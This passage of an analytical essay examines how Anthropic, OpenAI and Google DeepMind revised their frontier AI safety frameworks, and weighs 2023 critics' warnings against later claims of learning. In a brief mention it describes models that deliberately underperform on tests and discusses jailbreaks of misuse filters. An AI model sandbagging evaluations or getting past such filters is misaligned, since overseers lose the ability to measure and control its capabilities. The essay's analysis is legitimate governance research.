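Risk Reports are a real addition because they require Anthropic to estimate the overall risk that remains after its safeguards and to justify its decision to proceed. Earlier reports dealt with whether a particular model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards met the standard. Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

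The public goals are softer, but outsiders can check them. Anthropic gave its jailbreak-finding goal a deadline of January 1, 2027, and reported in October 2026 that it had met the goal. It had compared its automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September.

Outside review also became stricter, although it is required only in narrow circumstances. Version 2.1 only required Anthropic to ask experts for feedback. Under version 3.0, reviewers see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. They must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct.

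It is unclear how to count the new approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because it applies to a kind of argument that Anthropic originally tried to exclude. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make such a risk acceptable in its own. Version 3.0 lets the company rely partly on that comparison with other companies, with the board and the Trust as additional checks.

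Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not discuss two of the losses. Under version 2.1, executives who decided to deploy a model after a full assessment had to send the underlying report to the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.0, they approve a Risk Report and then share it promptly, and the reports follow a calendar instead of accompanying each release. Version 3.0 also has no counterpart to the emergency exercises.

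### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

| Version | Change | Governs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | AI research threshold refers to overall AI progress | Action | Unclear |
| | Feedback on Risk Reports need not come from separate reviewers | Disclosure | Looser |
| 3.2 | Trust can request outside review | Disclosure | Tighter |
| | Trust must approve the choice of reviewers | Disclosure | Tighter |
| | Trust must receive regular briefings | Disclosure | Tighter |
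| 3.3 | New definition of the novel weapons threshold | Action | Unclear |
| | Fewer models need a separate analysis between reports | Disclosure | Looser |
| 3.4 | AI research threshold leaves out speedups that other factors cancel | Action | Looser |
| | At least 200 employees see full reports, instead of all regular staff | Disclosure | Looser |
| | Reports can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier | Disclosure | Looser |
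| | Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Disclosure | Tighter |
| | Outside reviewers can each see only part of a report | Disclosure | Unclear |

The AI research threshold helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay could apply. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that the threshold meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity. It later gave the example that if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold requires growth of about 81-fold in a year, or two normal years' worth. This reading is more demanding, so Anthropic would reach the threshold later. But the original wording allowed either reading, so the change counts as unclear.

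The July 2026 change is easier to classify. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. The argument is reasonable, but the threshold now covers fewer situations. Any benefit to the company was brief, since Anthropic stated in a November securities filing that it had met the threshold.

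The new weapons threshold seems harder to meet in one respect and is easier in another. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The replacement requires a model that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic's log explained two of the looser disclosure rules by saying that some information was too sensitive to share with a growing workforce, and that the 30-day allowance would make thorough reports easier to produce. A new model used to need a separate analysis if it was significantly more capable than any model in the latest Risk Report. It now needs one only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed anywhere. This avoids repetition but also means fewer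 analyses.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also mixes tighter and looser rules. The company cut its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. It is unclear whether this loosened the rules, because Low and Medium had never prevented a release, though readers did lose a published grade for weaker models. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for the particular misuse it feared, but the new framework loosened this by no longer requiring it for every model. OpenAI tightened disclosure by adding Safeguards Reports, which explain how the protections for a dangerous model work and whether they are sufficient.

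OpenAI also created research categories for dangers it wanted to study but did not think were ready for firm thresholds. Some were new, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. Nuclear and radiological weapons had thresholds in 2023, so moving them to a research category loosened the rules. OpenAI also removed the thresholds for persuasion and added a clause about competitors.

Google DeepMind fits the pattern less well. Its February 2025 revision framed security levels as recommendations for the whole field, which is weaker than a promise, but its first framework had been openly exploratory and had promised little. The revision also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended these to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it added tracked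 capability levels alongside the critical ones. The extension to internal use is a counterexample to the idea that developers tighten only disclosure, because it places a condition on how the company uses its own models.

### More reporting, fewer limits

The table adds up Anthropic's changes through version 3.4.

| | Tighter | Looser | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on action, without testing | 4 | 12 | 5 |
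| Testing | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Disclosure and review | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Anthropic mostly loosened the limits on its actions and mostly tightened its disclosure requirements. Counting the testing rules as disclosure would give that group 14 tighter changes and 9 looser ones, which would weaken the pattern but not reverse it.

The count isn't weighted by size, so a regular briefing for the Trust counts as much as the promise to pause. It also leaves out changes in definition. In version 1.0, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. In version 3.0, it said it meant the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The thresholds still cover ordinary chemical and biological weapons, so the change may not have affected any decision yet. But the remaining promises to delay depend on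 whether "catastrophic risk" is contained, and the term now appears to cover less.

Some changes don't fit the pattern. Anthropic tightened four limits on its actions, two of them in versions 2.0 and 2.1, well before the version 3.0 rewrite. But those two were new thresholds for distant capabilities, and the heavier safeguards attached to them were largely unwritten. Version 3.0 then moved the state-level security they were expected to require into the industry recommendations, so the tightening never took effect. The other two limits came with version 3.0. One is a commitment to maintain ASL-3 whatever rivals do, which has a continuing cost. The other is a promise to match a rival's better safeguards, but it applies only if they would cost Anthropic about as much as they cost the rival, and Anthropic says it won't necessarily delay a model to match them.

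Since version 3.0, Anthropic has tightened four of its disclosure rules and loosened four. The tighter rules mostly give the Trust more power, while the looser ones let the company report less, use older information, and share it with fewer people. Staff may simply have learned which requirements were impractical in the first few months of preparing reports. Still, the loosening suggests that new disclosure rules can weaken in the same way as the limits they were supposed to make up for.

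Anthropic may yet address the speed of its work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The framework is still only planned, so it does not yet limit anyone.

The pattern fits a company that wanted more freedom and offered information in return. It also fits Karnofsky's account, in which staff learned that they could describe a risk honestly but could not specify the right response years ahead. Publishing a candid report can be embarrassing and expensive. But the evidence lacks a case in which experience led Anthropic to adopt a new limit that would stop it from doing something profitable. The commitment to keep its ASL-3 filters comes closest, but the company had already built them.

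### Whether the first draft was too strict

Most of the changes were released together with others, so they aren't independent, and it is safer to treat each version as a single decision. Four versions (2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4) had a clear net effect on the limits on action, and all four loosened them.

Under the assumptions used earlier, a rationalizing company would have a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of loosening its framework four times in a row. An honest company whose first draft was about right would have a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴), which gives a likelihood ratio of 10.5 in favor of rationalization. If the first draft was too strict, the honest company's chance rises to 41 percent (0.8⁴) and the ratio falls to 1.6. Starting from even odds, the probability of rationalization is 91 percent in the first case and 62 percent in the second.

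Parts of the first draft were probably too strict. They set exact numbers for things nobody could measure well. The sixfold buffer required a prediction that Anthropic says the science could not support, and a fixed share of compute for elicitation might be too much for one model and too little for another.

The draft was also too weak in places. It had no separate threshold for AI research. Anthropic later decided to require outside reviewers, wider internal access to reports and more powers for the Trust. It would not have needed these changes if the original had been too demanding throughout.

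Near-term safeguards don't seem to have been excessive. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 by itself and at reasonable cost. In 2023 it had described the ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that would take substantial effort and investment.

The case that the requirements were too strict is strongest for security against states. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, describes the highest of its security levels, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside the company. But the standard that version 3.0 moved into the recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower, and the quotation doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach. SL5 could still have become relevant, because Anthropic warned in the old policy that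 the higher AI research threshold might need more than its ASL-4 standard.

A standard can also be too strict because it demands more protection than the danger warrants, or because it demands more than one company can sustain while its rivals do less. Anthropic makes the second argument about state-level security. It still recommends roughly that standard to every frontier developer, including itself, once models can automate the work of top research teams.

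## Whether outsiders had predicted the problems in 2023

If Anthropic's first policy required more than a single company could sustain, someone might have noticed at the time. Many people read it closely, and several published their doubts within six weeks. They wrote before anyone knew which parts would fail, so hindsight could not have biased them.

Two outsiders wrote at length about the companies' policies in October 2023. Simeon Campos, who had spent several months studying safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) on October 25. It compares the new policies with an international standard for managing risk. Nate Soares, who wants an indefinite halt to progress toward AI smarter than humans, reviewed the policies on October 31, just before a British government summit on AI safety,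 in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute [MIRI], 2023).

The insiders should be considered separately because they helped design the idea or write Anthropic's version of it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general proposal on September 26, a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. METR, then called ARC Evals, credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Anthropic called ARC Evals' expertise "instrumental" in designing its tests.

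Three of these insiders also published personal views that October. Hubinger, who was involved in drafting Anthropic's policy, defended the approach on October 14. Christiano followed on October 24 and Karnofsky on October 27. Some of the sharpest warnings come from readers who replied to Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023).

Nearly all the early warnings concern Anthropic's text or METR's general proposal, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not yet published frameworks. These warnings provide little evidence of what those two companies should have known.

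| Later lesson | Early warning from an outsider | Early statement from an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds are ambiguous | Reader of Hubinger's post, October 2023: no consensus on how to interpret tests | Christiano, October 24, 2023: tests need a clearer relationship to risk |
| Tests cannot rule out danger | Another reader of Hubinger's post, October 2023: testing can reveal danger but cannot show safety | METR, September 26, 2023: reliable tests are "not assured" |
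| One company will not pause alone | Joe Collman, replying to Hubinger, October 2023: companies will press on when it counts | METR, September 26, 2023: a clause for continuing if rivals do |
| Security against states is out of reach | Campos, October 25, 2023: Russia or China could well steal an ASL-3 model | Christiano, October 24, 2023: "extremely difficult to achieve" |
| Governments will not act in time | Campos, October 25, 2023: too little time to update regulation | METR, September 26, 2023: the same clause allows for failed lobbying |

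### What Anthropic expected of its tests

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Others had expected this ambiguity. One reader, for example, had told Hubinger that the science of evaluation was extremely young and that the field had neither solid tests nor agreement on how to interpret the results.

Campos made the same point with an example from METR, in which a model would be dangerous if it let most people with a life-sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked why it had to be most of them, and whether it would be fine if only 10 percent could. He thought nobody could answer without first saying how much risk was acceptable, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity.

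Christiano (2023) supported Anthropic's policy but saw a similar weakness. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the policy's tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and asked for better ones with a clearer relationship to risk. This is close to a problem that later arose in biology, where Claude models passed the tests but nobody could say how much danger that implied.

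The reader aysja, who later objected to the 2026 rewrite, worried in 2023 that people would measure whatever was easiest to measure. Aysja compared this to neuroscientists who record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, then call the result attention, though they admit informally that they have no idea what attention is. Anthropic later described a similar problem, saying that the tests its models passed were mostly the ones it could run quickly and easily.

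METR expected its proposed policies to halt development at the right moments only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and it warned that researchers might be unable to build tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Anthropic later got a warning from its biology tests and could not tell whether it was a false alarm.

Another reader replied to Hubinger that testers might miss a way of drawing out a model's abilities, and gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step. A year later Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out this technique. The reader had been worried about methods nobody had discovered yet, so Anthropic's omission of a known method was a more basic mistake than the one predicted.

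Even so, Anthropic's claim of surprise is credible, because its staff had expressed confidence in the tests well before they had any reason to exaggerate their disappointment. Hubinger wrote that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make capability tests reliable. When a reader doubted this, he replied that such tests were "mostly a solved problem in theory". He thought the unsolved problem was how to test whether a model would choose to do harm. Another participant quoted Amodei as saying that the policy would slow Anthropic only where there was "a critical danger in this specific place". Amodei probably would not have put it that way if he had expected years of unclear results.

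Both men had an interest in making the policy sound workable. But Hubinger was arguing in detail with skeptics, and he readily conceded that nobody knew how to run the other kind of test. He would have had little reason to volunteer that if he were only promoting the policy.

The critics were right about the ambiguity, but their remedies would probably not have removed it. The kind of threshold Campos wanted requires a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. He thought forecasters and risk experts could do this with existing methods, but he also wrote that nobody could prove that GPT-5, then a future model, had a very low risk, as they can for a nuclear power plant. In his view, a company that cannot show the risk is acceptable has failed and should not go ahead. Anthropic found the same ambiguity and gave it as one reason for loosening its commitments. The company could have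 learned from experience that its tests were inconclusive, but not what to do about that.

Anthropic also said in 2023 that there was little point in defining the higher safety levels yet, since the definitions would almost certainly not last. A reader of Hubinger's post thought this was misleading. The reader argued that it was easy to write rules that would last, and that the hard part was writing ones that would also "allow scaling to continue".

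### METR's escape clause

METR dealt with competition in its first proposal. It saw that the policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could, and it suggested a clause that would let a developer continue under certain conditions:

- The developer believes that the risks from other companies' continued scaling are unacceptably high.
- It has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
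- It keeps working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included.
- It tells its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe.

Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitments worthless, because every company sees itself as one of the good ones. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral to say they were preventing a concentration of power. He also doubted that reporting to the authorities would restrain anyone, since a company would need the clause only if its government had already failed to act.

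Campos was glad that Anthropic had adopted a weaker version. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would consult the government first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

Soares asked what would happen if tests showed that the leading companies could not proceed safely while small research groups were not far behind. MIRI recommended that governments plan for this, and Soares had seen little discussion of it elsewhere. More than two years later, Karnofsky argued against pausing unilaterally on the basis of nearly the same situation.

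Joe Collman made the prediction closest to what happened, in a reply to Hubinger. He feared that safety advocates would get a policy adopted in the hope that it implied a later pause, "only to find that when it really counts" the companies read it differently and pressed on. He also objected that Anthropic's policy never said a pause might have to last for years. When Karnofsky explained in 2026 why the old requirements had become unreasonable, he listed a pause that could last years among the drawbacks.

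The clause supports Karnofsky's claim that the policies were never meant to make careful companies stop while others carried on. METR had published it in the first month, so he did not invent this idea in 2026 to excuse the rewrite. But other insiders gave readers a different idea. Hubinger wrote that the whole point of his post was that he favored pausing or stopping AI development and thought these policies were the best way to do it.

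Hubinger also explained why companies would agree to strict conditions. The strictest ones applied only to future models, and organizations give up potential future value more willingly than value they already have. He meant this as an advantage of the approach, but it is also a good explanation of why the promises would be hard to keep once those models were nearly ready to sell.

Some people worried from the beginning that the public would think the policies promised more than they did. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka suspected a "motte-and-bailey", in which people enjoy the benefits of a bold claim but retreat to a modest one when challenged. METR had defined the policies as stating what a developer "is prepared to handle safely". Habryka wanted the definition to say what a developer "claims" to be prepared to handle safely, and Mowshowitz (2023) agreed in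 *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*. METR did respond to one such complaint from readers, that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation, by revising the text on October 26 to say that it was not.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause by rewriting the policy, and never publicly invoked an escape clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old text and invoking the clause when the company needed it, but he thought that doing so would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop commitments "as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient". METR had wanted companies that went ahead to declare that their own scaling was no longer safe. The rewrite let Anthropic keep the option of going ahead without making that declaration, though Karnofsky did not believe it would have been true in February 2026.

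METR had also asked companies not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. The rewrite did well by that standard, since it took about a year and Anthropic published its reasons.

Anthropic already knew about its rivals in 2023, when it considered them and chose to allow only a narrow exception. In 2026 it reached a different answer. By then it had learned that clear evidence of danger would be hard to produce, which makes a lone pause less persuasive to others. It still did not know what happens when a careful company stops and its rivals continue, because no company had tried it.

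### Security against states

In its 2026 account, Anthropic says it recognized from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone, and it does not claim to have been surprised about security.

Insiders' writing from 2023 is consistent with this. METR said some capabilities, such as automating AI research, would require protections "very far from what can be achieved today". It suggested a policy might commit to an indefinite pause until those protections existed. Christiano expected security against motivated states to be extremely difficult. Campos thought even ASL-3 safeguards left a significant chance of theft by Russia or China, and said he knew no supporter of the policies who denied it.

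In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of world-transforming AI within a few years at more than 10 percent. If that happened, he wrote, adequate protection in time was "not realistic", partly because good information security could take years to build. In 2026 he confirmed that he had already thought model weights could not be protected from states on a very short schedule. He had supported the goal anyway, relying on companies to object if it was too much, while Anthropic was relying on help it hoped to get from governments.

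The RAND research that Anthropic cites in 2026 came out well before the rewrite. RAND announced the final report in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, on May 30, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first policy and 21 months before version 3.0. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues had already published an interim report in 2023. The final report found that RAND's highest security level, SL5, was not currently possible. SecurityWeek quotes a similar conclusion from the research, that protecting models connected to the internet from the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible".

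In their acknowledgments, Nevo and colleagues thank Karnofsky, among others, for contributing to the editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. He did not work for Anthropic then, and the report also had two peer reviewers, one from outside RAND. But he later led the rewrite, and he already knew the research when he joined the company. The finding is still good evidence that SL5 was out of reach, but Anthropic can't have learned it from running its policy.

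A year after RAND's report, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still described its required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning. This does not strictly contradict RAND's report, because the ASL-4 standard was roughly one level below SL5. But a reader of the policy would not have guessed how doubtful some of its supporters were.

Jeffrey Ladish, who ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, was more hopeful. In his early 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he agreed that the companies were falling behind but did not think they had to solve any new fundamental problem in science. If he was right, the obstacles were mainly time, money and willingness to slow down. Those are at least partly a company's own choices, so a company that calls a standard unachievable may mean only that it could not meet the standard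 at its current pace.

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly become significant for national security within two years (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

The main change between 2023 and 2026 was how soon the requirement would apply. In 2023 Anthropic could promise security against state attackers for models that were several generations away. By 2026 its leaders thought such models might be less than two years away. Anthropic comes fairly close to saying that it made a promise it doubted it could keep alone and must soon keep it. It deserves credit for that, but this is an admission about the original promise and has little to do with learning.

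### Hopes for government action

Optimism about governments was reasonable in 2023. Before its summit, Britain asked seven companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including responsible scaling. METR could also cite a California state senator and a British cabinet minister who had publicly discussed responsible scaling.

Hubinger described how governments might turn the voluntary policies into hard regulation. He called this one story of success and did not necessarily expect it to happen by default. In a reply to Campos, he predicted more confidently that the growing economic effects of AI would keep creating new opportunities for regulation.

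Campos thought governments had too little time to revise their rules before the risks became serious. He said the approach assumed they could, and that nobody had shown this was realistic. He also expected companies to promote a weak version of the approach, and policymakers to accept it because they would struggle to tell it from a strong one.

Christiano thought a global pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. He also complained that the tests were rough and not clearly related to risk. Together, these remarks cover most of Anthropic's later diagnosis, that governments wanted clear evidence and the tests could not provide it. But Christiano did not connect the two points, and he expected the policies to make regulation easier.

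In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that if there was little political support for strong regulation, it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". By 2026 support was weak, and he led the removal of such a pause from Anthropic's policy, the only one he worked on. He could fairly answer that he had meant standards shared by the whole industry, and version 3.0 of the policy still recommends strict conditions for everybody. But he had treated weak political support as a reason to value these commitments more, while Anthropic gave the political climate as one of its reasons for dropping its own.

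### The predictions that failed

Critics and supporters both made mistakes, and a fair account has to include them.

| Expectation in autumn 2023 | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests were mostly solved in theory | Hubinger | Wrong for biology, where results stayed ambiguous |
| Tests might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner | Soares, in MIRI's review | Wrong about the biology tests, which persuaded few people either way |
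| Anthropic would define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | A defender of the policy, replying to critics of Hubinger's post | Wrong, because Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025 |
| Anthropic had no convincing plan to stop jailbreaks | A critic of Hubinger's post | Too pessimistic, though determined attackers still get through |
| Policies would not become more ambitious within a few years | Campos | Right about most limits on action, wrong about disclosure |
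| The escape clause would destroy the commitments | Campos | Wrong about the route, since Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking a clause |
| Voluntary policies would make regulation easier | Christiano | Partly right, since several laws now require published frameworks |

Soares wanted a much stricter policy, but he and Anthropic both overestimated what the tests would show. He expected the tests to be useful mainly because they might make danger obvious, and Anthropic had the same hope for its thresholds.

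The critic who doubted Anthropic's plans for jailbreaks had good reason, since no company had managed to stop them. Anthropic kept its promise by building filters that made its models much harder to misuse, though a skeptic in 2023 could easily have grouped this promise with the one about states.

Christiano's prediction about regulation is hard to judge. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped shape the new laws, but Karnofsky thought in 2026 that no government had come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. Nobody can test some critics' belief that governments would have demanded more if the voluntary policies had never existed.

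METR was right that more than one developer would adopt a policy within a few months, since OpenAI followed Anthropic that December.

Some forecasts remain unresolved. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and got answers above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of reaching December 2026 without extinction would be about 92 percent, so survival so far is only weak evidence against those estimates.

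### How much a warning proves

Critics made so many predictions in 2023 that almost any failure would have matched one of them. The fact that someone predicted a problem therefore does little to show whether a developer's account of it reflects learning or rationalization.

Anthropic also received praise. *AI Safety Policies*, a review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave the company 82 percent and said it did particularly well on responsible scaling. As MIRI pointed out, the review judged only how well companies had answered the British government's questions. Soares himself ranked Anthropic's policy first, although he would have given every company an F. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early comparison of the policy with British guidance, recommended that Anthropic define risk thresholds that others could verify.

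A company can also be partly excused for discounting critics who would have objected to any policy that let it continue development. Soares regarded every technical step toward smarter-than-human AI as unacceptably risky, so Anthropic could learn little from his disapproval about which clause would fail first. Campos was more useful because he named particular faults and proposed corrections.

Some of Anthropic's later lessons do not appear in these early writings, including that testing every three months would crowd out work on better tests and that concentrating on stolen weights might draw attention away from ordinary security. Staff probably had to run the policy to learn these things. One reader of Hubinger's post partly foresaw the pressure on assessors, warning of "an unhelpful incentive to cut corners" if the company did not prepare for very long pauses, but did not describe how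 the pressure would affect judgments about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The central idea of version 3.0 is harder to explain as a discovery. In 2023 Collman suggested that companies write separate policies for what they would do alone and what they would do under a wider agreement. He thought this was a natural way for a company to say that it wanted very strict measures but could commit only to weaker ones alone. Campos similarly proposed that companies say that strong promises made alone would hurt them in the race, and publish another document setting out the measures they thought sufficient. They would also promise to follow those measures if all other large developers did.

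Version 3.0 has much the same structure, with one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for the whole industry. Hubinger had replied to Collman that antitrust law made an agreement between companies impossible at the time. But a company can publish both lists without making an agreement with its rivals, as Anthropic did 28 months later.

This earlier proposal weakens the claim that Anthropic needed experience to see the value of separating the two lists, but it does not show that the company knew its original design would fail. In 2023 Anthropic may have sincerely thought that one demanding list would push it harder and encourage others to follow, and its success with the ASL-3 filters suggests it was partly right. The more modest version would also have earned it less trust from people who wanted a company to bind itself, so Anthropic had a reason to prefer the demanding list, whether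 or not its leaders were aware of that reason.

Anthropic had the least excuse for ignoring doubts from METR and Christiano, who wanted these policies to succeed and had helped to invent them.

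## Whether the claimed lessons can be checked

The lessons that critics had not predicted are good candidates for real learning, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of them. That account is more credible if someone could detect a false claim in it.

Anyone can check some of the developers' claims now against public records. Checking others would require access to staff and files. Some claims are predictions, which can be checked later. The rest cannot be checked, usually because they are about what somebody felt or are too vague to contradict. These grades measure how easily a claim could be contradicted, not whether it is true or important.

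| Claim | Grade | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic | Public records | Publication dates |
| Claude models pass most quick biology tests | Public records, in part | Published scores and open benchmarks |
| About 8 percent of Anthropic's staff did security-related work in May 2024 | Access | Staff lists and a definition |
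| Anthropic's policy led it to build stronger safeguards against misuse | Access, in part | Internal plans and budgets |
| Well-known jailbreaks of the biology filters will be available one day in five to ten, or less | Later | Regular searches |
| One company may find the highest safeguards impossible | Later | A serious attempt |
| Karnofsky felt pressure to judge that models were below the thresholds | Not checkable | Nothing, though records show how staff made one such judgment |
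| OpenAI "learned a great deal" | Not checkable | Nothing, because it names no lesson |

Publication dates show that one of these claims is imprecise. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed "within a few months", but OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. The more important part of the claim is that Anthropic's policy encouraged them, which we can't check from the dates alone.

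The claim about biology tests is better supported. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks the company used. The model also scored 48 percent on a virology test where human experts score 22 percent.

### Precise claims that prove little

The 8 percent figure comes from the "Reflections" of May 2024, in which Anthropic counted employees working on "security-adjacent areas". Someone with a staff list could check it if the company explained which jobs qualified. But even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of learning, because Anthropic expected the share to grow as models became more valuable to attackers. It therefore had a commercial reason to hire these people with or without a safety framework.

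A less noticeable passage in the same post may be better evidence. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, had warned that testers might not be drawing out everything Claude 3 Opus could do. The company shared the team's comments with its board and summarized them for the US Department of Commerce. Five months later, it admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. An auditor could compare the team's comments with that admission. If the team had named those techniques in the spring, there would be a written record behind the claimed lesson, which called for stricter testing.

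Many of the other claimed lessons are too general to test. Anthropic reported that talking to a wide variety of experts was valuable and that putting numbers on threats helped it set priorities. Both statements are probably true, but almost any company would report the same after a year of this work.

### What the policy caused

Anthropic makes a larger claim when it says that its policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". For this to be true, the safeguards must be stronger and the policy must be the reason.

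Outsiders can check some of the first part. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have been active in the program. It had predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it said it had not learned of any since May 2025. Anyone can look for such jailbreaks, because the company defines "publicly known" as easy to find with an internet search.

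Outsiders cannot see other gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. Its public list of exempt users in February had included a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government customers on classified networks, and a few hundred others, but not contractors. A reader who relied on that list would have thought the filters covered more than they did and had no way to find out otherwise.

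Checking the second part of the claim would require internal documents, and even those could not show for certain what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Karnofsky offers one detail an auditor could look for. He says since the company published its first report on the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, staff discussing a change to the filters have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

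The February report does contain such explanations. Anthropic tightened its exemptions in November 2025 by granting them to individual employees of large organizations rather than whole organizations. It also put less effort into reviewing traffic after the fact, one of the four layers in its 2024 plan, because it had not found this "actionable enough to prioritize". This is among the clearest lessons in any of these documents because Anthropic states the measure, the result and the decision. But it does not say how many jailbreaks the monitoring caught, so only someone with internal access could judge whether the decision was sound.

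### Lessons without content

OpenAI and Google DeepMind give outsiders less to check. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had learned a great deal, but the closest it came to naming a lesson was saying that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up. This explains a change in its testing, and outsiders can compare the claimed pace with release dates. But it describes a development in the technology and doesn't identify a test that failed or a rule that staff found unworkable.

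OpenAI also said that the dangers it tracks should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It used these five criteria to reorganize its categories but didn't say what experience had shown the old ones to be wrong. The company was more specific in August 2026, when it linked its planned rewrite to the breach of Hugging Face, an outside victim that could contradict its account.

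Google DeepMind's September 2025 announcement is vaguer. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the company had incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", but they do not name any. They do explain some changes. For example, a new threshold for harmful manipulation grew out of the company's research on how AI systems manipulate people. In a note added in April 2026, the company said its new tracked capability levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. Staff may have found that the critical levels gave too little warning, but the company doesn't say so.

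The general statement is probably true, since Google DeepMind had been working with its framework for sixteen months and it would be strange if nobody there had learned anything. But the company could have written the same statement about changes it wanted for other reasons, so the statement provides almost no evidence that these changes came from learning.

### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one in which people do physical experiments) and that the results left the biological risk ambiguous. This claim matters more than most because the grey zone of ambiguous risk is central to the case for version 3.0. Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomized trial with results "forthcoming", but neither he nor the company identified the trial.

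The best public match is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. They thank four Anthropic employees for help with its design and operations, and one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found. The match is not certain, because the paper is dated six days before Karnofsky called the results forthcoming and the researchers also thank staff at several other AI companies.

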